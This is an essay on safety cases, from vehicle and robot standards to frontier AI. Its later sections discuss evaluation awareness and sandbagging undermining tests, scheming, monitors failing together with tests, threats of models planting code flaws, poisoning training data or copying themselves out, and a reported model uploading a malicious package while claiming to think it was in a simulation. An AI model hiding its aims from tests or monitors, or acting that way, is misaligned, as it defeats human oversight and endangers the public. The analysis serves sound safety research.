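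The layout and most of the wording carry over unchanged. MISRA mostly fills in the blanks that have obvious answers and leaves each manufacturer to define misuse. For a car that drives itself most of the time, misuse could include the driver falling asleep, and deciding what the car must then do takes far more work than copying the layout.

MISRA also warns that the top claim can be false even if the claims about the users, the vehicle and the supporting services are all true. For example, a car maker may assume that road crews keep lane markings visible, while the road authority assumes that cars can manage without them. No organisation is responsible for comparing such assumptions across the whole road system, and MISRA doesn't expect this to change. It recommends that each organisation at least publish the important assumptions it makes about the others.

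### A trial of software patterns

In *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues at York tested whether one set of argument patterns can serve very different machines by applying it to a driverless all-terrain vehicle and a safety-critical aircraft system. The patterns require developers to show, at every level of the design from the overall architecture down to the code, that the safety requirements suit that level and that the software meets them. Developers must also show that the design has introduced no dangerous errors and that they have considered how it could fail.

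The vehicle was the Wildcat, a BAE Systems prototype that navigates by GPS. When it loses the signal, it estimates its position from motion sensors, and the error in this estimate grows with time. One of its safety requirements was to keep to the last good path until the signal returned. The pattern has a blank for how the software could cause an accident, which this requirement didn't describe. The team had to restate the problem to say that the software might fail to plan a safe path without GPS, and the vehicle could then hit an object. The more detailed requirements included stopping the vehicle after 30 seconds without a signal.

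The aircraft system had a separate safety monitor, a program that blocks any command that would break one of its safety rules. Engineers planned to test each small unit of the monitor against its design specification. The patterns revealed a gap in this plan. If the specification misstated a safety rule, a unit could pass all its tests and still allow a dangerous command. The team also needed evidence that the specification stated the rules correctly, and development was early enough that they still had time to get it.

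The questions in the patterns therefore carried over from a land vehicle to an aircraft, but the teams supplied the hazards, requirements and evidence for each machine. The people who worked on the Wildcat had never used the patterns and had little experience of safety cases, but they found the patterns fairly easy to apply. The aircraft's developers noticed that much of their usual work was general quality control and did not address any particular way the software could cause harm.

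This is encouraging, but the researchers tested patterns that their own group had written, and no other team worked on the same systems without the patterns. A good reviewer might have found the gap in the test plan anyway. The trial also examined only the safety argument, so it can't show whether either machine became safer.

In *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), Gleirscher and Kugele surveyed two decades of research on patterns for designing safe systems and arguing about their safety. They found few studies that included a practical evaluation and a lack of research on how patterns improve claims about safety. People call patterns "best practice" or "proven", but Gleirscher and Kugele could not tell whether either term was justified. The evidence was better for design patterns, such as adding a backup computer, than for argument patterns.

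They suggest borrowing the idea of "proven in use" and recording where engineers have applied each argument pattern and whether certifiers accepted the result. Such a register would be useful, but acceptance is a weak measure of success, since the flawed Nimrod safety case was also accepted. A better register would also record faults later found in arguments built from each pattern.

### Machine learning and robots

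The York group has since written similar guidance for software that learns from examples. AMLAS, published in 2021, covers a single machine-learned component. Developers work through six stages, from defining the component's role in the system to checking it after installation, with an argument pattern for each. The stages cover matters that older software patterns did not need to cover, such as whether the training data represent the conditions in which the system will work.

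Developers have used AMLAS for different purposes. Borg and colleagues in Sweden applied it in 2022 to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that recognises pedestrians. SMIRK has to brake for a person in the car's path but not for a shadow, because braking hard could cause a collision from behind. York researchers also applied the method to a satellite system for detecting wildfires, which could miss a fire or report it in the wrong place. In health care, the same kind of analysis has to start from clinical hazards, such as a program recommending too high a dose.

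The six AMLAS stages stayed the same for the car and the satellite, but the safety requirements, data and tests were new. "Representative data" means images of pedestrians of different sizes and at different distances for SMIRK, and images of different landscapes and weather for the satellite. The SMIRK developers worked in a simulator, so their safety case shows that engineers can complete every stage for a small system, but a real car would need new evidence from real roads.

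A car with a component that recognises pedestrians well can still be dangerous, for example if its brakes respond too slowly. York's companion guidance, SACE, therefore covers the whole autonomous system and its surroundings, and developers can use AMLAS within it for the learned parts. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, also requires a safety case for the whole system. It lists many topics that the argument must address but sets no pass mark for driving performance. It was written mainly with self-driving cars in mind and was extended to heavy trucks in 2023. Developers can reuse most of the list for a truck, but they need new evidence on braking because a loaded truck has a much longer stopping distance.

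Companies that make and install factory robots mostly comply with set rules rather than write safety cases. The main standard, ISO 10218, revised in 2025, has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation. The company that installs the robot assesses the risks of the whole workplace, including fences, tools and the people nearby, but it doesn't have to write a safety case. The two-part division suits a robot arm that many customers will use in different ways.

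These rules suit walking robots less well, because stopping them can be dangerous. ISO has begun work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Until engineers agree on rules for such machines, a safety case may be particularly useful, because the manufacturer must explain why its chosen response to a fault is safe. But the case will be only as good as the hazard analysis behind it, and experience with walking robots among the public is still limited.

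### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the standard account of the Therac-25 accidents, criticised safety cases in 2011. Her main objection was that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons why it is. Leveson would rather have them look for ways it could cause an accident, as engineers do in a good hazard analysis.

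The Nimrod safety case is strong evidence for this view, because the people who wrote it already believed the aircraft was safe. Defenders of the method reply that this safety case was badly made. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but proposed the name "risk case", to remind the people writing one to look for risks. Bloomfield and Rushby's defeaters and countercases have a similar aim.

Another reply is that decisions made without a safety case can be biased too. Boeing and the FAA approved the 737 MAX without one, and both accepted an optimistic assumption about pilots. An explicit argument would at least have made that assumption visible to critics. Sujan and Habli compare a safety case to the discussion section of a research paper, which explains the evidence and admits its limits. But a researcher can also write a biased discussion, and readers depend on independent reviewers to notice.

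Leveson's objection is therefore strongest where review is weak. Sujan and colleagues found that researchers had paid more attention to writing safety cases than to reviewing them. They also report concern that regulators lack the staff and expertise to judge long arguments that each take a different form. Steinzor opposed introducing safety cases in the US petrochemical industry for this reason. A hospital with one part-time safety officer has the same problem, and an argument pattern could make it worse by helping people who understand little about a system produce a convincing document.

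### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Nobody has clearly shown that safety cases improve safety. A review of Britain's rules for major chemical hazards, which require a form of safety case, found no direct evidence that the rules had reduced the risk of accidents. Train accidents in Britain kept falling after the railways adopted safety cases in 1994, but they had been falling before, and privatisation was changing the industry at the same time. A study of oil and gas companies in Australia and New Zealand found that people in the industry still regarded safety cases as the most effective approach, despite problems in practice. Their opinion is informed, but their industry had already invested in the method.

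Major accidents are too rare for accident counts to show much about whether safety cases work. Suppose, for illustration, that an industry has one major accident every 10 years on average and that safety cases halve the rate. The chance of seeing no more than one in the next 20 years would be 74% with safety cases and 41% without them, so a regulator who saw one in that time could conclude very little. Critics point out that serious accidents still happen in countries that require safety cases, but this proves little, since accidents would continue even if the method prevented half of them.

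Sujan and Habli add that safety cases vary widely and that their supporters seldom explain how a safety case is supposed to prevent harm. One company may change a design as a result of preparing its safety case, while another hires a consultant to describe a design that is already finished. A study that counted both as "using safety cases" could miss a benefit in the first company.

Hospitals could provide better evidence, because harm to patients is common enough to measure. If a group of hospitals had 400 serious medication errors a year and safety cases halved that number, the change would be obvious within months. The NHS could test this by helping some trusts meet its revised standards a year before the others and recording errors in both groups. The trusts would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an error, because staff who have just learned to look for hazards are likely to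 report more errors.

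## May frontier AI safety cases borrow from older industries?

The accidents AI developers most want to avoid, such as an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help, would be catastrophic the first time. Developers therefore cannot judge safety cases by counting errors before and after adopting them, as a group of hospitals could. When researchers asked how a developer could show in advance that a model was safe enough to release, they turned to industries that already had to answer such questions.

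### What AI researchers borrowed

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) was one of the first detailed proposals for AI safety cases. Its six steps are modelled on failure modes and effects analysis. The developer describes the AI system and the decision to be made, lists the outcomes it must rule out, and justifies its assumptions about the setting. It then divides the system into parts, assesses what harm each part could do alone, and then assesses what harm the parts could do together. The system can include millions of running copies of a model and the people who review flagged outputs.

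Clymer and colleagues also sorted the possible arguments into four types:

- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- Control: the model could not cause one with the existing safeguards in place.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause one but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- Deference: credible AI advisers judge the model to be safe.

They expect developers to move down this list as models become more capable. Inability and control arguments both depend on the model's abilities staying below some threshold, so *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that both will eventually fail.

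Buhl and colleagues followed in October 2024. By then 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks (company-wide policies for managing the risks of AI), and four had done so. A safety case covers a single system. Buhl and colleagues want it to show that the company followed its own policy and also to justify that policy, for example by explaining why a model below the company's capability threshold is safe enough.

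In August 2024, the AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* announced a British government research programme on safety cases, using the Ministry of Defence's definition of the term. In November, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out in *Safety case template for frontier AI* how a developer could argue that a model gives hackers no dangerous help. In 2025, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argued in *Safety Cases* that the method could help developers keep the promises in their frameworks. In the institute's summary of that work, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model. The open questions included how to word the top claim and how to measure confidence in an argument.

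Some developers now publish something close to a safety case under another name. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still current in December, commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the threats, the evidence about the models' capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The policy also recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety once its models reach certain capabilities. The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) consists mainly of eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims. Google DeepMind's safety framework includes safety cases.

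### The argument for borrowing

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, reconstruct the reasoning behind this work as follows:

1. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases.
2. Those industries offer useful techniques that can be translated to frontier AI.
3. Therefore, developers should use safety cases for frontier AI.

They add that if AI researchers do not carry over any of the relevant techniques, the second premise becomes irrelevant and the conclusion loses its support.

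The first premise is true, but it is only about whether safety cases are used, and there is little evidence that they prevent accidents. The second premise combines many separate claims, one for each technique. A notation for drawing arguments could work for AI even if a numerical failure target does not, so each technique needs its own justification.

Buhl and colleagues also argue for safety cases on grounds that do not depend on other industries. Writing out an argument helps developers and outsiders find its gaps, and letting developers choose their own evidence suits a technology that changes quickly. If the comparison with nuclear plants failed, the argument for AI safety cases would be weaker, but these reasons would still support it.

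### The charge that only the name carried over

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases have kept the name and basic idea used in older industries but dropped much of the substance. Safety engineers begin by identifying hazards and agreeing on what counts as harm. The AI papers mostly begin with dangerous capabilities and consider only catastrophes. Clymer and colleagues give thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage as examples. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level, and who decides this.

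They also object that the AI papers focus on the decision to release a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it confirm only part of that. A developer that tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong has not explained why its choice of training data and methods should have produced a safe model.

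The remaining complaint is about missing reasoning. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, the claim about new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. The evidence is that the developer watches for such attacks, would revise the safety case if one appeared, and would respond effectively. Adelard's rules for this notation let authors leave out reasoning that their readers already understand, but here the gap matters. Noticing and responding to an attack limits the damage, but the risk is acceptable only if the response comes soon enough, so a written warrant would have to include a time limit.

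Some of this criticism concerns emphasis. Buhl and colleagues do mention safety cases that begin before development and change throughout a system's life, and Goemans and colleagues chose to cover only the release decision. Feakins and colleagues are also less convincing when they object to Clymer and colleagues' idea of reviewing a "risk case" alongside the safety case. They point out that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, which were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. But Bloomfield and Rushby's countercases serve much the same purpose as risk cases, so safety engineers disagree about this.

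Feakins and colleagues work through an alternative in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top goal is that the AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below this are two hazardous events: the model having dangerous capabilities relating to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at release and afterwards.

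They also show how a developer might reduce the weapons risk step by step. The model learned about weapons from its training data, and there is too much data to remove every trace. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer also teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risks, including side effects such as a model that flatters its users.

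Unlike a set of release tests, this layout gives training decisions a place in the argument. But its evidence is cited from published research rather than results for a particular model. The layout does not make those results easier to get, which is the hard part for deceptive alignment.

### Two replies

Goemans and colleagues write that the older literature offers "only a foundational methodology" and does not necessarily transfer well to frontier AI. The AI Security Institute similarly considers experience with safety cases for less capable models helpful but insufficient. Researchers still disagree, for instance, about whether a sufficiently capable model would try to undermine its safeguards, a question that does not arise for railway brakes.

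Feakins and colleagues accept part of this, since they expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI. But the novelty of the hazards does not address their other complaints. A developer has no failure statistics because the hazards are new, but that doesn't explain why the developer would start writing the argument only after training.

Ryan Greenblatt raised a different objection in a 2025 post for Redwood Research, *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. As Feakins and colleagues describe it, Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they harm developers' own thinking, and wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues see this as the familiar complaint about "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its writers already believe. The objection also resembles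 Leveson's criticism. But Feakins and colleagues want developers to write fuller safety cases, and Greenblatt wants them to publish risk reports instead.

Risk reports and safety cases may not differ much in practice. Anthropic calls its documents Risk Reports and promises in its policy to put significant effort into investigating "the case for risk". But the August report argues from numbered claims to a conclusion that the risk is low, so its writers face the same temptation as safety case writers. It is unclear whether the different name changes how they think.

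### Notation

By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation. The notation contains no facts about aircraft, so it is probably the easiest part of a safety case to borrow. The AI Security Institute is unsure how much structure is appropriate, because the crucial details will depend on scientific debate about experiments. A diagram can show which claims depend on that debate, although it cannot settle it.

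Even just numbering a report's claims makes it easier to pinpoint a disagreement than it would be in a continuous essay. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi goes through the August report claim by claim. He thinks Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is probably true for now, but he rejects Claim 7, that the list of threats is sufficient.

Notation was also useful in the older industries because an independent assessor read the argument and a regulator could reject it. Frontier AI has only part of this arrangement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on the risks of automating research in Anthropic's February report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

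METR later reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the internal version and that Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions, but a railway could not give its assessor such terms. METR expects different terms in future.

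### Defeaters

Defeaters also carry over well, and Goemans and colleagues include them in their template. In the older industries, engineers could usually investigate a defeater with a new test. If someone doubted that a train's brakes would work on wet leaves, the railway could test them on a track covered in wet leaves, and the brakes would perform the same whether or not engineers were watching.

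An AI model might behave better when it is being watched. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness" and deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". This possibility is an unusual defeater because it can weaken many pieces of evidence at once, and the obvious way to investigate it is to run more tests, which the model may also recognise.

Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure of support, which compares how probable the evidence is if a claim is true and if it is false, can show how much evaluation awareness weakens a safety test. Suppose, for illustration, that a safe model passes the test with probability 0.95 and an unsafe one with probability 0.10. A pass then gives the claim that the model is safe a support of about 0.8, which is strong. If the unsafe model recognises the test 80% of the time and then behaves just like a safe one, its probability of passing rises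 to 0.78 and the support falls to about 0.1. This fits thezvi's objection that evaluation awareness damages the evidence most when the model is dangerously misaligned, which is exactly the case that matters.

Asking the model what it believes may not settle the question either. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, but there was clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make the situation clearer, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

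### Hazards first

A hazard analysis works best when engineers know what a machine is for. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* why this is harder with AI. Developers train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover many of its capabilities afterwards. Its behaviour also depends on the prompts, tools and data that people give it.

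Goemans and colleagues deal with this by dividing cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer looks for the easiest ways the model could cause harm. One example is helping a technically trained person with no security expertise find flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. If the model can't give even this much help, it is unlikely to help with harder attacks, including ones that nobody has listed. This covers a long list of hazards efficiently, but it assumes that what is hard for people is also hard for the model. For novel attacks, the template replaces part of the hazard analysis with a commitment to monitoring after release.

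The August report lists eight ways a misaligned model could do serious damage, such as planting hidden flaws in code, poisoning the training data of later models, or copying itself out of the company's systems. Thezvi objects that a developer who has prepared for eight listed threats has learned little about how it would cope with a ninth. He also thinks the list focuses too much on deliberate harm and neglects harm a model causes as a side effect of pursuing something else.

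AI developers can borrow the practice of identifying hazards before testing, but they have a much weaker basis for claiming that their list of hazards is complete. The FDA asks pump makers to argue separately that their list is complete, and it can compare that argument with thousands of reports about pumps already in use. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes.

### As low as reasonably practicable

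Feakins and colleagues recommend the British principle of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which lets a developer stop reducing a risk once further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. They note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would seem infinite, and they suggest that ALARP eases this problem.

If the harm is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate to reducing the risk, so the developer could never stop adding safeguards. If the harm is very large but finite, the developer can apply ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) only if it can estimate the probability. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a billion people, a safeguard would halve its probability, and society is willing to spend £2 million to prevent one death. If the probability is one in a million, the safeguard prevents 500 deaths on average and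 is worth about £1 billion. If experts can only say that the probability is between one in 100 million and one in 10,000, the safeguard is worth between £10 million and £100 billion, a range that could justify almost any spending decision.

Railways and oil companies can use ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") because they have accident data, established ways of costing safety measures, and a regulator that decides which risks are intolerable regardless of cost. Frontier AI developers mostly have to make these judgements themselves, even though the general public bears the risk.

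Unlike ALARP, Anthropic's policy also lets the company justify going ahead partly by a marginal risk analysis, which considers how much risk its models add to the risk from other developers' models. Anthropic reasons that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. This may be true, but the operator of an unsafe oil platform can't justify it on the grounds that other platforms are also unsafe. The policy still requires Anthropic to report the absolute risk, and its board and an oversight trust must approve any decision in which marginal analysis plays a major role.

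The general habit behind ALARP is still useful, because a developer can list the safeguards it rejected and explain why, even if it can't quantify the benefit of each.

### Numerical targets

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case in which the risk is unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in 10 million or more. Clymer and colleagues give an example limit of a 0.1% probability of catastrophe during a deployment window, the period the safety case covers. If that window were one year, their limit would be 10,000 times higher, for harm of roughly similar severity. Both figures are only examples, but no regulator or accident data was available to bring them closer together.

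Engineers can justify a numerical target for a valve or relay by counting failures in thousands of similar parts. Demonstrating Buhl and colleagues' figure from experience would take 30 million years without a catastrophe, by the 3/n rule. Running a million copies of the model would not shorten this to 30 years, because the copies share the same faults and could all fail together.

Goemans and colleagues therefore use a qualitative threshold. They argue that linking test results to a number would suggest more rigour than is yet possible. Anthropic also describes risk in words. According to thezvi, the August report argues that the risk from misalignment is very low but rates it "low" to allow for greater uncertainty. Raising the rating by one grade is cautious, but nobody can check whether one grade is enough.

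Numbers are more useful for the lower-level claims in the argument. A developer can count how often a filter blocks dangerous requests, and 30,000 blocked attempts without a miss would limit the failure rate to about one in 10,000 at 95% confidence. This limit applies only to requests like those in the test. Attackers look for requests the developer did not try, so they choose the operational profile and will choose the one that is worst for the filter.

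### Integrity levels and capability levels

Feakins and colleagues suggest that AI already has something like a Safety Integrity Level (SIL). Several developers define thresholds of dangerous capability and call for stronger safeguards at each one. Both schemes require more care as the danger grows, but they differ in other ways.

| | Safety Integrity Level | AI capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
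| Applies to | One safety function | A whole model |
| Based on | The risk that the function must reduce in a particular machine | What the model could do or help someone do |
| Leads to | Development methods that a standard requires | Safeguards or arguments that the developer's own policy calls for |
| Who defines the scale | A standards body | Each developer |

The most important difference is that each SIL comes with methods for engineers to follow, based on long experience of what prevents faults. Even safety engineers have doubts about how well this works for software, and AI developers have much less experience to draw on. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy matched each capability level with required safeguards and committed the company to pausing if it could not provide them in time. Since February 2026, the policy has called for arguments instead.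 Anthropic found that specific lists of controls for future capabilities were "overly rigid".

The thresholds also change. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026, and admits that it has been difficult to define in practice. There may have been good reasons for each revision, but a company that sets the thresholds for its own product can always change them. Thezvi expects developers to do this whenever a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless. A manufacturer of train controllers can't redefine SIL 3 when its product falls short. Feakins and colleagues sensibly propose industry standards for the AI levels, which would at least prevent developers from redefining the levels themselves.

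They also cite a result that looks like the start of a scale for rating safeguards. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method reduced a model's scheming, or covert pursuit of its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. A safety function that reduces risk more than tenfold falls in the SIL 1 range. But researchers measured this reduction in tests, and a model that had only become better at recognising tests could have produced the same figures.

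### Independent safeguards

Engineers often protect a machine with two safeguards, so that one works if the other fails. This works only if the safeguards fail for different reasons. The backup unit on Ariane 5 failed along with the active one because both ran the same software.

AI developers similarly combine tests before release with monitoring afterwards. Suppose, again for illustration, that tests and monitoring each catch 90% of dangerously misaligned models. If the two are independent, only 1% of such models escape both. But a model that passes the tests because it is good at hiding its aims will probably be good at hiding them from the monitors too. If monitoring catches only 20% of the dangerously misaligned models that pass the tests, 8% of all such models escape both.

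Claim 6 of the August report is that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from widespread misalignment that nobody has detected. Thezvi objects that such misalignment would already have escaped detection, so there is less reason to trust safeguards that depend on detecting it. He also reports that Anthropic acknowledges a similar dependence elsewhere, since many of the other claims fail if Claim 1 is false and the models do have strong covert capabilities.

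Some safeguards, such as limits on which files and networks a model can reach, depend less on the model's honesty. They work even if it hides its intentions, as long as it can't break through them. Someone still has to check that the safeguards are running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that the bioweapon filters had been off for contractors for eleven months. The underground railway tests its emergency-stop controllers every month, and a similar routine could have revealed much sooner that the filters were off.

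An AI safety case may also depend on evidence that the system itself helped produce, a problem that older industries never faced with systems such as train controllers. The August report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the risk assessment. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments, and that developers would then have to consider whether a model had manipulated the evidence.

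### Stable components

Aircraft software normally stays fixed after certification, so the evidence still describes the program in service. A developer can also keep a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged after testing, but it usually can't keep the model's surroundings fixed. Lee and colleagues point out that new prompts, tools and data sources can change the risks even if the model stays the same, and that companies that build products on someone else's model may not control when it changes.

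Buhl and colleagues' example includes a safety margin for a year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, plus some further training. It requires a new safety case when these changes exceed the margin. The margin resembles the application conditions of a component, but nobody knows how large it should be. Anthropic dropped a fixed sixfold margin from its policy in 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to support a precise figure.

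An argument can also be out of date when it is published. Anthropic's August report, published on the 14th, described the company's models and safeguards as of 15 July. The policy allows a gap of up to 30 days and requires a separate analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model between reports.

### Templates written for AI

Some of the borrowed elements fit poorly, so researchers have written argument patterns specifically for AI, which they usually call templates. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, the developer first turns the general claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into specific risk models. The developer then chooses "proxy tasks" that stand in for real attacks, such as competitions to find hidden flaws in software, and finally tests the model on these tasks in several ways, for example alone or working with a person.

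In the template, the inference from the tasks to real attacks rests on a side-claim that the tasks and test conditions represent real situations. Stating this claim is good practice because anyone who reuses the template can see what to check. For an inability argument, Clymer and colleagues also require that the developer train the model specifically to do the tasks before concluding that it can't, and that the people looking for dangerous uses be about as resourceful as real attackers. The template no longer applies once a model can do the tasks, and the developer then needs a control or trustworthiness argument instead.

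In January 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed a more general set of reusable templates, based on a review of 112 studies. They classify the claims, arguments and evidence that AI safety cases use and combine them into four patterns. The patterns cover capabilities that developers discover through testing, systems with no correct answers to test against, models that keep changing, and decisions that depend on a threshold.

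For systems without known correct answers, the pattern is to argue that the AI is no worse than whatever it replaces. This is the reasoning behind predicate devices in medicine, and it has the same weaknesses. Lee and colleagues note that the existing human or automated system was often never certified, and if each new AI system became the baseline for the next, small losses in safety could add up, as with hip implants.

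Lee and colleagues illustrate their templates with an AI system that helps a government evaluate companies' bids for public contracts. Officials can compare the system's rankings with those of human evaluators and correct a mistake before they sign a contract. A developer who used the same templates to argue that a model will not help make a biological weapon would have no such comparison and might get no chance to correct a mistake.

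## Can a frontier model's safety case be reused by its customers, or for the next model?

A company that builds a product on someone else's AI model is in much the same position as a railway that buys an emergency-stop controller. Both want to rely on the supplier's safety case and argue only about their own part of the system. The model's supplier also wants to reuse the case for its next model. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case detailed enough to test this kind of reuse, and in 2026 researchers tested whether a customer could use it.

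### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the case in May 2025. They claimed that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims. This is an inability argument, so DeepMind only had to show that the model could do little damage even if its aims were bad.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument built on two claims. DeepMind first argued that a scheming model would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. It would have to conceal its actions as well as the most skilled humans can, but would need only a basic knowledge of what it is and of the setting it runs in. DeepMind then argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. If both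 claims are right, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming.

The evidence that the model lacked the abilities came from proxy tasks. The model solved 2 of 5 stealth challenges and 2 of 11 situational awareness challenges, according to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Google concluded that the model had not reached any of the "critical capability levels" in DeepMind's safety framework and was unlikely to pose a significant risk of severe harm.

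The evidence that a model would need situational awareness and stealth to scheme was weaker. For situational awareness, DeepMind cited two papers as expert consensus. For stealth, it argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under comparable oversight would need comparable skill. The premise about stealth matters a great deal to a customer because it depends on Google's oversight as well as on the model.

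### The external review

Six reviewers examined the case using Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, which came to roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified the case's top-level claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers praised the company for publishing its tests and for setting out its argument more explicitly than most developers do.

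They first had difficulty working out what the claim covered. DeepMind's diagram refers to "AI model X" in "deployment Y". The paper does not explain whether the system is the model alone or also includes its tools, memory and surrounding software. It limits the case to "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or across all of Google, a company with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search.

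DeepMind also did not define "severe harm". It had written in another paper that society should set the threshold. That is reasonable, but nobody can check a claim about severe harm without a threshold. The reviewers therefore chose their own, based on New York's RAISE Act and a British government risk scale. They counted harm as severe if a single incident caused losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

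They then looked for people who had caused severe harm under ordinary oversight without special stealth, and found two examples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

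CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' threshold. Both incidents were accidents, and DeepMind could reply that its case was about scheming, but part of its argument rests on the broader premise that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. The CrowdStrike incident refutes that premise as a general statement. Google's checks may be stronger than CrowdStrike's were, but DeepMind did not describe them in enough detail for the reviewers to tell.

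The reviewers also found that the test results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show the two abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities it would need to cause harm in real use. The small number of tasks is one reason for caution. If we treat the 11 situational awareness challenges as a random sample of similar ones, a model that solved 2 of them could have a true success rate as high as 47%, at 95% confidence.

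DeepMind also had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. The argument needs the model to lack only one of the two abilities, so a wrong result on one would not by itself defeat it. But DeepMind used the same kind of test for both, and a model that recognised the tests could have failed both sets on purpose.

The reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had relied on the case when it decided to release the model. Google cites the case in its model card, but DeepMind's framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers held the case to the standards they would expect for a release decision. Those standards may be harsh if DeepMind intended the case only as research, but a customer who wants to rely on the case for a real decision needs them.

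### A trial with a robot maker

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) tries to use DeepMind's case as a component safety case for a fictional customer, RobotCorp. The company makes robots that share a workspace with people, for example in car factories and biology labs. Its chief executive wants an AI coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write robot software faster and more cheaply.

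RobotCorp already has an adequate safety case for code written by people, so the team only had to address the new risks from scheming and the agent's mistakes. The company requires a very low risk of physical harm to its own staff and its customers' staff. It also wants any losses from the agent's faulty code to stay below $10 million. Four people worked on the problem for 12 weeks, some as experts who wrote the safety argument and some as managers who had to decide whether to accept it. A team leader and Bloomfield supported them.

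The team found three mismatches between DeepMind's case and RobotCorp's needs.

| | DeepMind's case | RobotCorp's needs |
|---|---|---|
| Place of use | Inside Google, under Google's oversight | At RobotCorp, under its own oversight |
| Harm to rule out | Above $1 billion, on the reviewers' reading | Above $10 million, with a very low risk of physical harm |
| State of the argument | Several defeaters unresolved | An argument sound enough to build on |

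These mismatches correspond to different steps in the test for reusing a component. The supplier assumes oversight that the customer may not provide. The guarantee is weaker than the customer needs. Because of the unresolved defeaters, DeepMind has not shown that its guarantee holds even under its own assumptions.

The oversight assumption is the most fundamental problem. Barrett and colleagues argue that DeepMind's inability case is really a control case, since it depends on the safeguards around the model. A customer who buys the model does not get Google's oversight with it. In an early draft, the RobotCorp team assumed that its oversight of human programmers would work equally well for the agent. It withdrew this assumption for lack of evidence and designed new controls.

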